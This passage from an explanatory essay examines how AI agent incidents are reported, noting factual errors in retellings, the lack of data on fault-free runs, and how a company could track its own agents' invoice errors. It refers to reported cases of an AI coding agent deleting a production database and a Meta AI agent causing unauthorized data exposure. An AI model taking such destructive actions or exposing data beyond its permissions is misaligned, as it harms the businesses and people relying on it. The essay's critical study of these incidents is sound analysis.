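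Errors can multiply when an incident is retold. Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), which the AI Incident Database includes in its PocketOS entry, dates the deletion to "Friday, April 25", although 25 April was a Saturday. Leib wrongly describes Cursor as Railway's product. OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary of news coverage, refers to "Meta's OpenClaw", although the tool was only similar to OpenClaw. Anyone who counts incidents from such databases should trace each entry to its original source, because ten articles may rest on one person's post.

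The most important missing figure is the number of runs without a fault. TechTarget's *AgenticOps for infrastructure faces a deterministic dilemma* (2026) fairly calls the stories of deleted inboxes and databases "anecdotal". The PocketOS accounts are compatible with one deletion in 10,000 runs with comparable access or one in 10 million, and they don't show whether people with the same token would have done better. Knight's loss was far larger than any reported in the agent cases because of the sums its router handled, so it isn't evidence that ordinary automation is more dangerous than agents.

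A company can collect the missing figures for its own workflow. Each month, it could record how many invoices its agents processed, how many payments its checks held back, how many of those payments were wrong, and how many errors it discovered only when a supplier complained. This record would include the faults that checks caught, which would never make the news, and the thousands of invoices that went through without trouble.
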